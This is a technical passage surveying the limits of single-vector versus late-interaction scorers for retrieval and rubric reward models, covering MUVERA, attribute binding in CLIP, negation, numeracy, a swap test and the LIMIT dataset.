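*MUVERA* (Dhulipala, Hadian and colleagues, 2024) approximates the numerical values of late-interaction scores with a single dot product, by turning each set of vectors into one long vector. Random planes divide the space into regions, and each region gets its own block of entries in the long vector. For a query, the block holds the sum of the query vectors in that region. For a document, it holds the average of the document vectors there, or the nearest document vector if there are none. The dot product of the long vectors compares each query vector with the document vectors in its own region, which probably include its best match.

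For texts with at most M vectors each, M^O(1/ε²) dimensions are enough to approximate the late-interaction score, averaged over the query vectors, to within ε. In practice, vectors with far fewer dimensions are still useful. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, Dhulipala and colleagues used 5,120 dimensions, about half as many numbers as a typical passage's original vectors contain. For 95 percent of queries, the passage with the highest late-interaction score was among the top 75 by dot product. A search engine can then rescore those 75 with the original vectors.

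*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that some collections need a dimension of (ε²M)^Ω(1/ε), even if the single vectors are chosen with knowledge of the whole collection. This left a gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² in the exponent. A month later, *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (Jayaram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to M^(c/ε^(2−2δ)) for any fixed δ between 0 and 1, where the constant c depends on δ. The exponent can thus be arbitrarily close to 1/ε², so no method can improve much on MUVERA for all collections. An automated system at Google based on Gemini first found the proof.

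Jayaram's hard case is a criterion of the form "meets at least one of these k conditions". The late-interaction score is 1/√k whether the response meets one condition or all of them, and 0 if it meets none. It is hard to keep a dot product flat in this way, because it tends to rise with each additional condition met. A polynomial that approximates the flat shape needs a degree of order √k, and the pattern matrix method again converts that degree into a dimension.

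Yet the same table is easy to put in order. Agarwal and colleagues score each response by the number of conditions it meets minus the number it fails, suitably scaled, so a response that meets none scores lower than every other response. This takes N dimensions for N features. The scores are very different from the late-interaction scores, but the verdicts are all correct.

How the score is used determines which of the two problems matters. Best-of-n sampling on one criterion uses only the order of the scores. A rubric reward adds scores from different criteria, so their sizes matter too. In Jayaram's table, a raw dot product would need a very high dimension to stay within 1/8 of 1 for every "yes" and within 1/8 of 0 for every "no". Using a threshold to convert the dot product into a verdict before adding removes the need for such a high dimension.

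For the AND-of-OR table, even reproducing the order of the scores is difficult. This is consistent with MUVERA's guarantee. When averaged over the m criterion vectors, the late-interaction scores of passing and failing responses differ by 1/(m√L), which is 1/(2m²) for L = 4m². Preserving that gap requires ε below 1/(4m²), which makes the exponent in MUVERA's bound of order m⁴.

### How far the theorem reaches

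The theorem's construction is far larger than any actual rubric. Each block in the table has 17⁶ features, about 24 million, and there are 4m³ blocks. For m = 2, that is about 770 million features per response and about 10²⁴⁶ criteria. The late-interaction scorer needs one vector per feature, while a thousand-token response has only a thousand vectors. The constant in 2^Ω(m) is also unknown, so the theorem gives no specific dimension for m = 2 or m = 5.

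Razborov and Sherstov's table has only 125 features for five requirements, which looks more realistic, but its lower bound is derived from the table with the large blocks. Their table needs about 14,000m requirements to contain that table for m requirements, so the large constant has only moved into the exponent of the bound. Derived this way, the bound gives no information about criteria with fewer than about 28,000 requirements.

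The guarantee for late interaction also weakens as a criterion combines more requirements. The average gap of 1/(2m²) is 0.125 for two requirements, 0.02 for five and 0.005 for ten. The gap shrinks partly because the theorem uses a large number of options per requirement. With three options each, five requirements have a gap of 0.115.

The lower bound also assumes that every verdict is correct. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the exponential difference remains if a small fraction of the responses to each criterion is allowed to be out of order.

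Real token vectors are also more regular than the theorem's. In *EigenLI*, S, Basu and colleagues (2026) found that a document's vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. They score a document by how much of each query vector falls inside its subspace. A dot product of 8,256-entry vectors computes this score exactly. Across 13 retrieval datasets, its ranking quality was on average about 70 percent higher than that of MUVERA with 10,240 entries. The method works because of this regularity and would fail on the theorem's table, where every response has a vector along every axis and responses differ only in the signs of those vectors. The squaring in the score removes the signs, so all responses would get the same score.

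*NeoMME* (2026), which introduces an encoder for text and images, cautions that such constructions don't establish an advantage for late interaction on every task. For criteria of ordinary size, evidence of an advantage has to come from experiments, such as those on ANDOR, a shopping benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built on the AND-of-OR form. The theorem does show that one long vector cannot always replace many short ones using similar resources.

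### What late interaction still cannot do

Like a separable scorer, late interaction computes the response vectors without access to the criterion. This does no harm in the hand-built scorer because every feature has its own vector. A trained encoder has one vector per token, and if none of them encodes the property that a new criterion depends on, taking the maximum over them cannot recover it.

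The second restriction is that the score adds up the matches independently. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a small trained component to weight the query tokens, which the standard sum treats equally. Weights can make the dose count for more than the greeting, but a strong match on one requirement can still make up for a missing one.

Suppose each of five requirements scores between 0.6 and 0.9 when a response meets it and 0.3 when it does not. A response that barely meets all five scores 3.0, while one that meets four strongly and misses the fifth scores 3.9. For the sum to act as an AND of m requirements, the gap between the lowest "met" score and the highest "not met" score has to exceed m − 1 times the spread among the "met" scores. The construction satisfies this because all its "met" scores are identical. Training has to make them nearly identical, which gets harder with every added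 requirement.

*Quantifying and Expanding the Theoretical Capacity of Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* (2026) proves that the score can evaluate ANDs of ORs in which no condition is negated. An OR of ANDs, such as "cites a trial and gives its size, or cites a guideline and gives its date", must first be rewritten in that form. This example becomes four requirements with two options each, but ten alternatives of two conditions each become 2¹⁰ requirements under the standard rewriting.

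Negation is a problem because adding a vector to a response can never lower a maximum. A criterion such as "does not suggest ibuprofen" therefore can't work by detecting ibuprofen and subtracting. Agarwal and colleagues' scorer handles this by giving the response an explicit vector for every absent feature. A real encoder would need to mark the absence of ibuprofen and of everything else a criterion might prohibit. This matters for rewards because rubrics often prohibit content, as many HealthBench criteria do.

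The same work proposes Signed MaxSim, which lets criterion vectors have negative weights so that a match can lower the score. On a synthetic retrieval task whose queries contained only negations, it raised a ranking measure from 0.008 to 0.788, out of a maximum of 1. One of the researchers reported that ordinary late interaction did well on queries like those in its training data, and that the two methods performed about equally on standard retrieval tasks. So the encoder can learn some way to represent absence, but what it learns may not generalize.

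The maximum also discards everything below the best match, as *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) observes. For the criterion "gives at least three examples", one excellent example produces the same match as five, unless the third example's vector encodes that it is the third. The notes also describe a bias towards longer passages, regardless of relevance, in models with causal encoders, where each token's vector depends only on the text before it. Appending a sentence leaves the earlier vectors unchanged and adds new ones, so no maximum can fall. Most language models are causal, and a late-interaction reward that is built on a causal model and has no negative weights could never penalize a response for anything added at the end.

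### Splitting a criterion into parts

A developer can also handle the logic outside the scorer. The painkiller criterion splits into two parts, one for each requirement. A separable scorer gives each part its own vector, and ordinary code combines the resulting scores.

A single thresholded dot product can represent a list of alternatives, so they don't need to be split. The first score is the number of dose units given minus 0.5. The second is 0.5, plus 1 for a daily maximum, minus 1 for a second painkiller. Both are dot products with the same short list of features, and each is positive exactly when its requirement holds. Responses A, B, C and D get 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5 on the first score and 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5 on the second. The smaller of the two scores is 0.5 for A and B and −0.5 for C and D, which gives the right verdicts.

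Adding the raw scores would undo the split, because the sum is again a single dot product, and here it gives 1 for all four responses. The scores have to be combined nonlinearly, for instance by taking their minimum, or by applying a threshold to each and then an AND. With such a step, the 21-entry vector for twenty features can handle AND-of-OR criteria with any number of requirements, using one dot product per requirement. The same method works for "warns about liver damage exactly when it recommends paracetamol", which code can check by comparing two separate verdicts.

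The usual rubric reward does not require a response to meet every condition, even if each condition is scored correctly. With five equally weighted conditions, a response that meets four receives 80 percent of the reward, which may be what the developer wants.

Errors also accumulate when every part has to pass. If the scorer recognizes each met requirement 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a response that meets every requirement passes 77 percent of the time when there are five requirements and 60 percent when there are ten. The parts must also share a threshold, because a scorer that ranks responses well on every part can still give wrong verdicts if "met" begins at 0.2 for one part and at 0.6 for another.

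A person or a language model has to split each criterion into separate conditions and decide how they combine. For example, "dose and warning signs or a referral" could require either a referral or both the dose and warning signs, or it could require the dose plus either warning signs or a referral. Each criterion is split only once, so this adds little to the work of scoring many responses.

Splitting a criterion into atomic criteria cannot supply information that the response vector lacks. It also helps little with conditions that relate parts of a response to each other, such as "the daily total equals the single dose times the number of doses". This condition would need a separate atomic criterion for every combination of numbers, unless the response encoder had already checked the arithmetic. A response that gives the dose of one drug and the side effects of another would pass both "gives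 a dose" and "lists side effects", although the developer wanted both for the same drug.

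## Criteria about which property belongs to which thing

A scorer has to represent which property belongs to which thing to tell whether a dose and a list of side effects concern the same drug. Researchers call this binding, and most work on it uses models that match images with captions. The standard example is a picture of a red car and a blue dog. The captions "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" contain the same words, so only the pairing of colours with objects shows which caption is right.

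The same difficulty arises in text over who did what to whom. A criterion for a legal summary might be "States that the plaintiff owes the defendant money". Swapping the two nouns reverses the criterion's meaning without changing which words it contains. A separable scorer turns each version into a vector without access to the response. If the two vectors are nearly identical, every response gets nearly the same score on both versions, including a response that has the debt backwards.

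### The distance inequality

Let f be a response vector of length one, and let g₁ and g₂ be the vectors of two criteria. The response's scores differ by ⟨f, g₁⟩ − ⟨f, g₂⟩, which equals ⟨f, g₁ − g₂⟩. The dot product of a unit vector with another vector is never larger than the other vector's length, so

|⟨f, g₁⟩ − ⟨f, g₂⟩| ≤ ‖g₁ − g₂‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the two criterion vectors. The inequality holds for every response, every response encoder and any number of dimensions. Anyone with the criterion encoder can compute the limit.

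In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) measured this distance for CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores an image against a caption by the dot product of two unit vectors. In the B/32 version, a caption and its colour-swapped counterpart are on average 0.237 apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.97. At that distance, no image can score more than 0.237 higher on one caption than on the other. An image reaches this gap only if its vector points exactly along the difference between the captions, and it would then score only 0.118 on its own caption.

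The limit is tighter if the responses are also similar to each other. Write sᵢⱼ for the score of response i on criterion j, where response 1 meets only criterion 1 and response 2 meets only criterion 2. Then

(s₁₁ − s₁₂) + (s₂₂ − s₂₁) = ⟨f₁ − f₂, g₁ − g₂⟩ ≤ ‖f₁ − f₂‖ · ‖g₁ − g₂‖

If both distances are 0.237, the two gaps add up to at most 0.056. Two long responses that differ in a single sentence may well be closer than 0.237.

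Even a gap of 0.01 is enough to rank every pair correctly if it is always in the right direction. But wording, length and topic also affect the scores, and their effect can easily be larger than 0.01.

### Whether an ideal encoder could exist

In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether any assignment of unit vectors to images and texts could do everything users want from CLIP: identify the objects in a picture, distinguish different pairings of attributes and objects, represent spatial relations and handle negation. They argue that an assignment that identifies the objects cannot do any of the other three.

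The argument about binding starts with the best vector for an image of two objects, defined as the one most similar to the two single-object images and least similar to images of everything else. If the object vectors are spread evenly in all directions, this is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length one. The vector of a red car is then written as the car's vector plus a multiple of the vector for "red". A scene with a red car and a blue dog becomes car + dog + red + blue, which is also the sum for a blue car and a red dog.

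The first step assumes more than the task requires. A picture's vector identifies the objects in it if it scores them above absent ones, and many vectors do this without maximizing that particular sum. Lo keeps this weaker requirement and adds that each image must score at least some margin higher with its own caption than with any other scene's caption. Vectors that satisfy both requirements exist whenever the number of objects per scene is at most half the number of dimensions. So no theorem can show, without further conditions, that separable scorers cannot bind properties to objects. Lo's conditions leave out one of Kang and colleagues' requirements, that images of the same object stay close together whatever its colour. It is not known whether restoring this requirement would make an ideal encoder impossible.

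A small example shows how one vector can store pairings. Assign each word a list of +1s and −1s:

- car: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- dog: (1, 1, −1, −1)
- red: (1, 1, 1, −1)
- blue: (1, −1, 1, 1)

Multiply the lists entry by entry within each pair, then add the pairs.

| Scene | Car with its colour | Dog with its colour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue dog | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
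| Blue car, red dog | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 2) |

The two sums have a dot product of 0. When they are scaled to length one, each scene scores 1 against its own description and 0 against the swapped one. Adding the four word vectors instead would give (4, 2, 2, 0) in both cases, so no scorer could then tell the scenes apart.

Long random lists work almost as well as these hand-picked ones. Lo proves that the gap between the right caption and the swapped one is close to 2/k for a scene of k objects. In simulations with lists of 4,096 entries, the gap was 0.9995 for two objects and 0.2493 for eight.

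For a reward model, the more relevant case is a criterion about one pair and a response that contains many, such as a list of drugs and their doses. A response vector that stores k pairs this way scores about 1/√k on a pair it contains and about 0 on any other. With fifty pairs, the score is about 0.14, roughly three times the random noise in a 512-entry vector, so a vector of ordinary size can store a good number of pairs.

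The same vector can't be used for simpler criteria, such as whether a scene contains a car, because the product of "car" and "red" resembles neither word's list. Lo addresses this by adding the object's own list to each pair, which halves the swap gap.

### Similar wording and separate meanings

Binding is possible in principle, so any limit must come from a further condition, and Lo studies three. The first is that paraphrases should have similar vectors. The vector for "a blue dog and a red car" should be close to the vector for "a red car and a blue dog", and the vector for "a blue car and a red dog" should be far from both, although all three phrases use the same words.

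Lo makes this precise with an anchor, a vector that depends on the words of a caption but not on how they pair up, such as the vector for "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". Suppose the original and swapped captions each have a dot product of at least 1 − δ with the anchor. For unit vectors, each caption's squared distance to the anchor is then at most 2δ, so the two captions are at most 2√(2δ) apart. By the distance inequality, no image can score more than 2√(2δ) higher on one caption than on the other. Lo calls this bound the smoothness–binding frontier and shows that some sets of vectors come arbitrarily close to it for small δ.

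Lo measured 18 text encoders on 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. For CLIP B/32, δ averages 0.112 and the ceiling averages 0.936. The actual distance is 0.237, or 25 percent of the ceiling. All 18 encoders fall between 25 and 35 percent. The highest is NegCLIP, with a distance of 0.320. Its developers trained CLIP further, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Lo concludes that the demand for similar paraphrases is not what limits today's models.

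That conclusion depends on the choice of anchor. Lo proves that if the anchor is the midpoint between the two caption vectors, the distance almost exactly equals the ceiling for any closely spaced pair. Lo means to exclude the midpoint because it would make the theorem trivial. But with two objects and two colours, the midpoint is the same whichever pairing is correct, so it seems to satisfy Lo's definition. The 25 to 35 percent figure therefore partly reflects how far the list-like anchor caption is from ordinary captions. Lo used only one anchor template and plans to test a second. The measured distances do not depend on the anchor.

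### What training pays for binding

The second condition concerns the training data. CLIP's training raises each image's score with its own caption relative to its scores with other images' captions. Lo analyses a simplified version with one wrong caption at a time and the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the right caption's score minus the wrong one's. Let π be the fraction of wrong captions that are swaps.

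A scorer that ignores pairings gets m = 0 on every swap, so its loss there is ln 2, about 0.69. On other captions it can do about as well as a scorer that binds. Its total disadvantage is therefore at most π ln 2, plus small terms for swaps that occur by chance and for unrelated captions that are hard to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 10,000 is a swap, learning to bind improves the loss by at most about 0.00007. A scorer that gets every pairing backwards does little worse, with a loss that exceeds the correct scorer's by π times the average swap gap, again apart from small terms. In simulations, both results held to within 0.006.

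This theorem applies to scorers of any form. A joint scorer trained with the same loss on the same captions would gain just as little from binding, so the result does not count against separable scoring in particular. The theorem also does not prove that training will fail. The best possible scorer does bind, but many other solutions are nearly as good, and the theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

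Adding swaps helps to a limited extent. In a companion experiment on photo captions that Lo reports, raising π from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on swaps from 0.62 to 0.70 and left ordinary retrieval unchanged. Something else must cause most of the remaining errors. For text criteria, swapped versions are easy to write, so a reward model's developers can choose π.

### Nested statements

The third condition is nesting, as in "the tenant said that the landlord had promised that the agent would pay". Lo considers encoders that build a vector for such a sentence level by level. At each level, the encoder multiplies the vectors of b parts by +1/−1 lists that mark their roles, adds them and rescales the sum to length one. A change inside one part then makes up only 1/b of the difference at the next level. For a swap at the bottom of a structure with D levels, the gap is

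m(D) = 2 · b⁻ᴰ

With two parts per level, the gap is 1 for one level, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for three. Lo estimates the noise in a 512-entry vector as 10/√512, or 0.44, so a linear readout could detect a swap at two levels but not at three. A lower noise estimate raises the limit to about four and a half levels.

The formula is exact when the component vectors are perpendicular. For a finite number of dimensions, the proof relies on a bound on how far a random quantity strays from its average (a concentration estimate), but Lo has proved only the statement about the average. The law applies only to encoders that combine vectors in this recursive way, which a transformer need not do. Lo has not yet measured nested captions on real encoders. The 18-encoder comparison covers only pairs of coloured objects, with no relations or counting.

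### Does the distance predict errors?

SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, pairs each image with a correct caption and a fluent but wrong one. Lo ran 14 models on 4,757 of its items, for a total of 66,598 decisions, and compared accuracy with the distance between the two captions.

| How the wrong caption differs | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 0.266 | 0.649 |
| Two attributes swapped | 0.305 | 0.684 |
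| Relation replaced | 0.339 | 0.701 |
| Attribute replaced | 0.410 | 0.828 |
| Object replaced | 0.490 | 0.929 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but it is based on five points. Captions with a replaced word also differ from swapped ones because a model can reject them by detecting that the picture has no such object. The results for individual items are more convincing, with accuracy rising steadily from 0.58 for the tenth of items with the smallest distances to 0.93 for the tenth with the largest.

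Distance is much less useful for comparing models. Across the 14 models, the correlation between average distance and overall accuracy is 0.07. DAC-SAM, a fine-tuned version of CLIP, reached an accuracy of at least 0.85, compared with 0.775 for CLIP B/32, even though its captions were slightly closer together on Lo's colour scenes. An image encoder that makes better use of the existing distance between captions would explain this. The distance limits what an encoder pair can achieve on an item, and most pairs stay well below that limit.

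### Where current image models stand

Flaws in the early benchmarks made progress hard to judge. In Winoground (2022), models had to match two images with two captions made of the same words, but the photographs were found separately, so they differed in much more than what distinguished the captions. In ARO (2023), wrong captions were generated in bulk, and some were ungrammatical shuffles that a model could reject without using the image.

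SugarCrepe removed the ungrammatical captions, but *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that when the wrong caption adds something, it is nearly always longer, so a model could get nearly all of these items right by choosing the shorter caption. The swap items are more informative. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-type model from Google, scores 89.0 percent on additions, 86.0 on replacements and 71.9 on swaps, compared with 50 for guessing.

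Training on swapped captions can also produce a narrow skill. CE-CLIP, which was trained this way, scored 77.0 percent on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps. A successor benchmark, SugarCrepe++, adds a paraphrase of the correct caption and requires the model to score both correct versions above the wrong one. CE-CLIP scored 32.3 percent on that benchmark, about the same as guessing.

*CompoSET* (October 2026) is the most tightly controlled test so far. Delisle and Perona (2026) made 1,776 pairs of nearly identical images by editing one detail in each of 80 realistic scenes many times, for instance turning a red tin blue. About 8 percent of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with 97 percent in earlier benchmarks. All 22 dual encoders tested scored at or below chance.

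If the four scores are random, the chance of choosing the right caption for both images of a pair is 25 percent. A scorer that always prefers the same caption gets 0 percent. When the two images are close together and so are the two captions, ⟨f₁ − f₂, g₁ − g₂⟩ is tiny, and even a slight general preference for one caption exceeds it. Given the inequality, scores below chance are therefore expected and do not mean that the encoders have learned pairings backwards. Only 350 of the 1,776 edits swap something between two things. The rest change a single property, count or position, so the benchmark measures sensitivity to small differences more than binding in the strict sense.

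Keeping more than one vector per text and image recovers some of the lost information. Kang and colleagues took a frozen CLIP model, computed the similarity of every word piece to every image patch, and trained a small network to score the resulting table. Accuracy rose from 20.2 to 39.9 percent on a binding test where chance is 25 percent, and from 63.1 to 95.7 percent on another, made from images in the Natural Colors Dataset, where chance is 50 percent. The small network was also trained on about 20,000 examples with deliberately difficult wrong captions, so part of the improvement may come from those examples rather than from the extra vectors.

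### Reversed roles, negation and numbers in text

A reward model compares two texts, so evidence from sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence as a single vector, bears on it more directly. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared four language models' internal representations of sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with those of rewritten versions. Similarity depended much more on grammatical form than on whether the roles were the same or reversed. People's similarity ratings did reflect the roles.

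Some of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did capture who acted on whom, but this information had little influence on the sentence's overall vector. None of the four models was trained to produce sentence embeddings, and the largest had 8 billion parameters, so newer encoders may do better.

Dedicated embedding models keep some of this information. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 of them on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and an altered version with similar wording but a different meaning. The models placed the altered version at least as close to the original as the paraphrase in 20.8 percent of cases when the alteration reversed roles, 29.2 percent when it added or removed a negation, and 31.0 percent when it replaced a word with its opposite. The models did worse when the paraphrases used very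 different words, which suggests that shared vocabulary accounts for much of the similarity they compute.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a deployed safety check that raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" at a similarity of 0.9608. That similarity corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so if a separable scorer used the same encoder, its scores for any given response could differ by at most 0.28 between the two instructions.

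Frias also shows that a test can easily exaggerate the problem. People usually reverse a sentence by changing one word and paraphrase it by changing many, so in a typical test set the reversals share more words with the original. On such a set, all nine encoder configurations appeared to rank reversals closer to the original than paraphrases almost every time. Frias then compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best configurations ranked the paraphrase closer 79 to 90 percent of the time, while the encoder in the deployed check was near chance, though each condition had only ten pairs. A joint model did not solve the problem in this case, scoring 53 percent on new texts from a separate authoring session.

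Negating a concept clearly changes its vector but does not reliably reverse the ranking. According to *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a concept moves its vector in an image-and-text model by 31 percent of the vector's length, in a fairly similar direction for different concepts. A shift that is the same for every concept mostly adds a constant to each image's score. To rank images without a dog above images with one, the shift would have to cancel the part of the vector that represents "dog", so each concept would need a different shift.

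In document search, joint models have an advantage on negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Newer separable models improved on older ones, but only cross-encoders and language models that reorder a list of documents did reasonably well both on these pairs and on queries that exclude something. After further training on one of the two tasks, only the cross-encoder also improved on the other.

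Numbers may be the most serious weakness for rubrics, since so many criteria contain them. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the figure, such as 20 or 5 percent. The question corresponds to a criterion and the answers to responses. The models chose the right answer 54 percent of the time on average, where chance is 50 percent. The best single result was 74 percent, for decimals such as 0.8, and accuracy on four-digit numbers was at chance level. These encoders would be a poor choice for scoring a criterion such as "gives a daily maximum below 4,000 mg".

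### The swap test

Anyone with access to a separable reward model can test it for binding. The test uses two criteria that contain the same words with the roles exchanged, and two responses to the same prompt, one meeting each criterion. A response's scores on the two criteria can differ by at most the distance between the criterion vectors multiplied by the length of the response vector. It also helps to compute the distance between each criterion's vector and the vector of a paraphrase. If paraphrasing a criterion moves its vector further than exchanging the roles does, the wording may affect scores more than the meaning.

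Then compute all four scores. Suppose that they come out as follows.

| Response | "Plaintiff owes defendant" | "Defendant owes plaintiff" |
|---|---|---|
| A: the plaintiff owes | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| B: the defendant owes | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The scorer fails because B scores higher on the wrong criterion than on the right one, and A scores higher than B on both. But A scores 0.03 higher on the first criterion than on the second, and B only 0.01 higher, so a cut-off of 0.02 on this difference would separate the responses. Subtracting each response's score on the wrong criterion from its score on the right one gives 0.84 − 0.81 for A and 0.79 − 0.80 for B, which add up to 0.02. If this sum is positive for nearly all pairs, the vectors contain the information about which property belongs to which thing, and correcting for each criterion's tendency to score high or low may be enough to use it. If the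 sum is negative as often as positive, no such correction will help, and the encoders need different training or the scorer needs a different form.

Delisle and Perona calculate that with random scores, one pair in six would pass all four comparisons. Out of 100 pairs, about 17 would pass by chance, and rarely more than 24. The pairs should cover several kinds of relation, and a second person should write some of them, because Frias found that the accuracy of a correction fitted to one set of texts fell from 75 percent to 53 percent on another. Pairs that differ in a negation or a number fit the same format. Running the same pairs through a joint scorer tests whether they are fair. If the joint scorer also fails them, the cause may be the training data or ambiguous wording rather than separation.

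## Controlled experiments on dimension and learning

When a separable scorer fails, its vectors may be too short to represent a correct set of scores, in which case longer vectors would help. Alternatively, correct vectors may exist that training did not find, in which case different training would help. Researchers have tried to distinguish these causes with search tasks, and in most of these experiments the vectors were long enough to represent correct scores.

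### Vectors without an encoder

Weller and colleagues removed the encoder, gave every document and query its own unit vector, and adjusted the vectors' entries directly by gradient descent. Each pair of documents had its own query, for which those two had to outscore all other documents. Weller and colleagues then added documents until the optimization no longer reached perfect accuracy.

The limit was 14 documents with 5 dimensions, 47 with 12 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fits these limits closely. Extrapolating the curve gives limits of about 4 million documents with 1,024 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096, which Weller and colleagues consider too few for web search.

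With 5 dimensions, gradient descent handled collections of at most 14 documents. This is a limit on what the optimization finds, since the polynomial construction handles every pair in a collection of any size with the same number of dimensions, although its margins are tiny. Gradient descent fell short partly because the loss function favoured wide gaps between scores.

Wang and colleagues optimized only the document vectors and set each query vector to the average of its two relevant documents' vectors. The number of documents then grew exponentially with the dimension and soon exceeded the cubic curve. A search over all possible query vectors includes these averages, so in principle it should do at least as well. However, the two experiments also used different loss functions and step sizes, so averaging may not account for the whole improvement.

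Averaging works because random unit vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The average of two of them has a dot product of about ½ with each and about 0 with the others. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, which agrees with the logarithmic requirement that Bangachev and colleagues proved.

Neither experiment uses text. They test whether suitable vectors exist and whether gradient descent can find them for a fixed list of queries. An encoder also has to produce the right vector for a query it has never seen.

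### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a text version of the task, a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, such as quokkas or apples. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents are relevant. All the relevant documents come from a set of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

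Recall at 100 is the percentage of relevant documents that appear among the 100 highest-scoring documents. The table gives results for four single-vector models, the late-interaction model GTE-ModernColBERT, and BM25 (a standard keyword-matching formula).

| Scorer | Full version, recall at 2 | Full version, recall at 100 | Small version, recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
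| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| GritLM 7B | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Promptriever 8B | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Random guessing would give a recall at 2 of 4.3 percent on the small version. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents in one prompt. The texts therefore contain the information needed to answer the queries, in a form that a model can use when it reads them together.

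A lack of dimensions cannot explain the errors on the small version, because 12 free dimensions are enough for it and the single-vector models in the table have 3,072 or 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses there. One more dimension would be enough for the full version, since the other 49,954 documents can all share one vector that scores low on every query.

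A separable scorer could answer queries about any of the roughly 1,850 things that people in LIMIT like, but it would need one entry for each thing, as in the checklist construction. BM25 works similarly, since its score is a dot product of two long vectors with one entry per word, but it depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and Qwen3 Embedding's by 38.9 percent.

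Weller and colleagues also found that scores rise with vector length. Promptriever's recall at 2 on the small version rose from 6.1 percent with 32 entries to 54.3 percent with 4,096. But they made the shorter vectors by cutting entries off the trained ones, which removes whatever information those entries held. Training a separate encoder for each length would be a fairer test.

### Training on LIMIT

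Weller and colleagues ran such a test with the encoder ModernBERT Embed Large. When they trained it on LIMIT's own test queries, recall at 2 was 85.5 percent with 32 dimensions and 96.5 percent with 1,024. Training on similar queries about other things, again with 1,024 dimensions, gave a recall at 2 of 1.0 percent and a recall at 10 of 2.8 percent. Changing the training queries thus changed recall at 2 by 95.5 points, compared with 11 points for a 32-fold change in dimension.

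They concluded that LIMIT is intrinsically hard and that unfamiliar text is not the problem. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, reached the opposite conclusion about unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 encoder on 848 queries about things the test queries do not mention, and recall at 10 rose from about 1 to 40 percent.

Much of that improvement may come from learning which 46 documents ever serve as answers. The last row of the table gives the expected recall of a model that puts those documents first in random order, without matching any query to its documents.

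| Training of the Qwen3 encoder | Recall at 2 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| 848 other queries | 12.45 | 39.70 | 100 |
| 800 of LIMIT's queries, tested on the other 200 | 4.75 | 18.00 | 100 |
| Core documents first, in random order | 4.35 | 21.74 | 100 |

The encoder trained on 800 of LIMIT's own queries did about as well as ordering the core documents at random. The one trained on 848 other queries did better, so it learned some matching. S and colleagues also tested a LIMIT-trained encoder on Atomic LIMIT, a version in which every item is a single token and similar items are rare. Its top 100 results included none of the relevant documents. Training on queries that each name two things worked better, with a recall at 2 of 28.4 percent on LIMIT and 21.7 percent on Atomic LIMIT.

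The change of wording in Atomic LIMIT helped late interaction much more than the single-vector encoder. Without fine-tuning, late interaction's recall at 2 rose from 27.4 to 96.8 percent, so most of its errors on LIMIT came from items that share words, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". The single-vector encoder's recall at 10 rose only from about 1 to 3 percent.

Fine-tuning on LIMIT raised the late-interaction model's score there to 100 percent and barely affected its performance elsewhere. On MS MARCO's web passages, its recall at 100 fell from 83.0 to 82.0 percent, while the single-vector encoder's fell from 63.1 to 38.1 percent. A developer who fine-tunes a separable reward model on a difficult type of criterion should therefore check that it still handles other types.

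S and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference between the two scorers. In their simplified model, each liked item has a random unit vector, and a document's vector is the sum of 48 of them, scaled to length one. Adding items therefore lowers the score for each one. A relevant document scores about 1/√48, or 0.14, on a query for one of its items, while irrelevant documents score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With late interaction, each item keeps its own vector, so a match scores 1.

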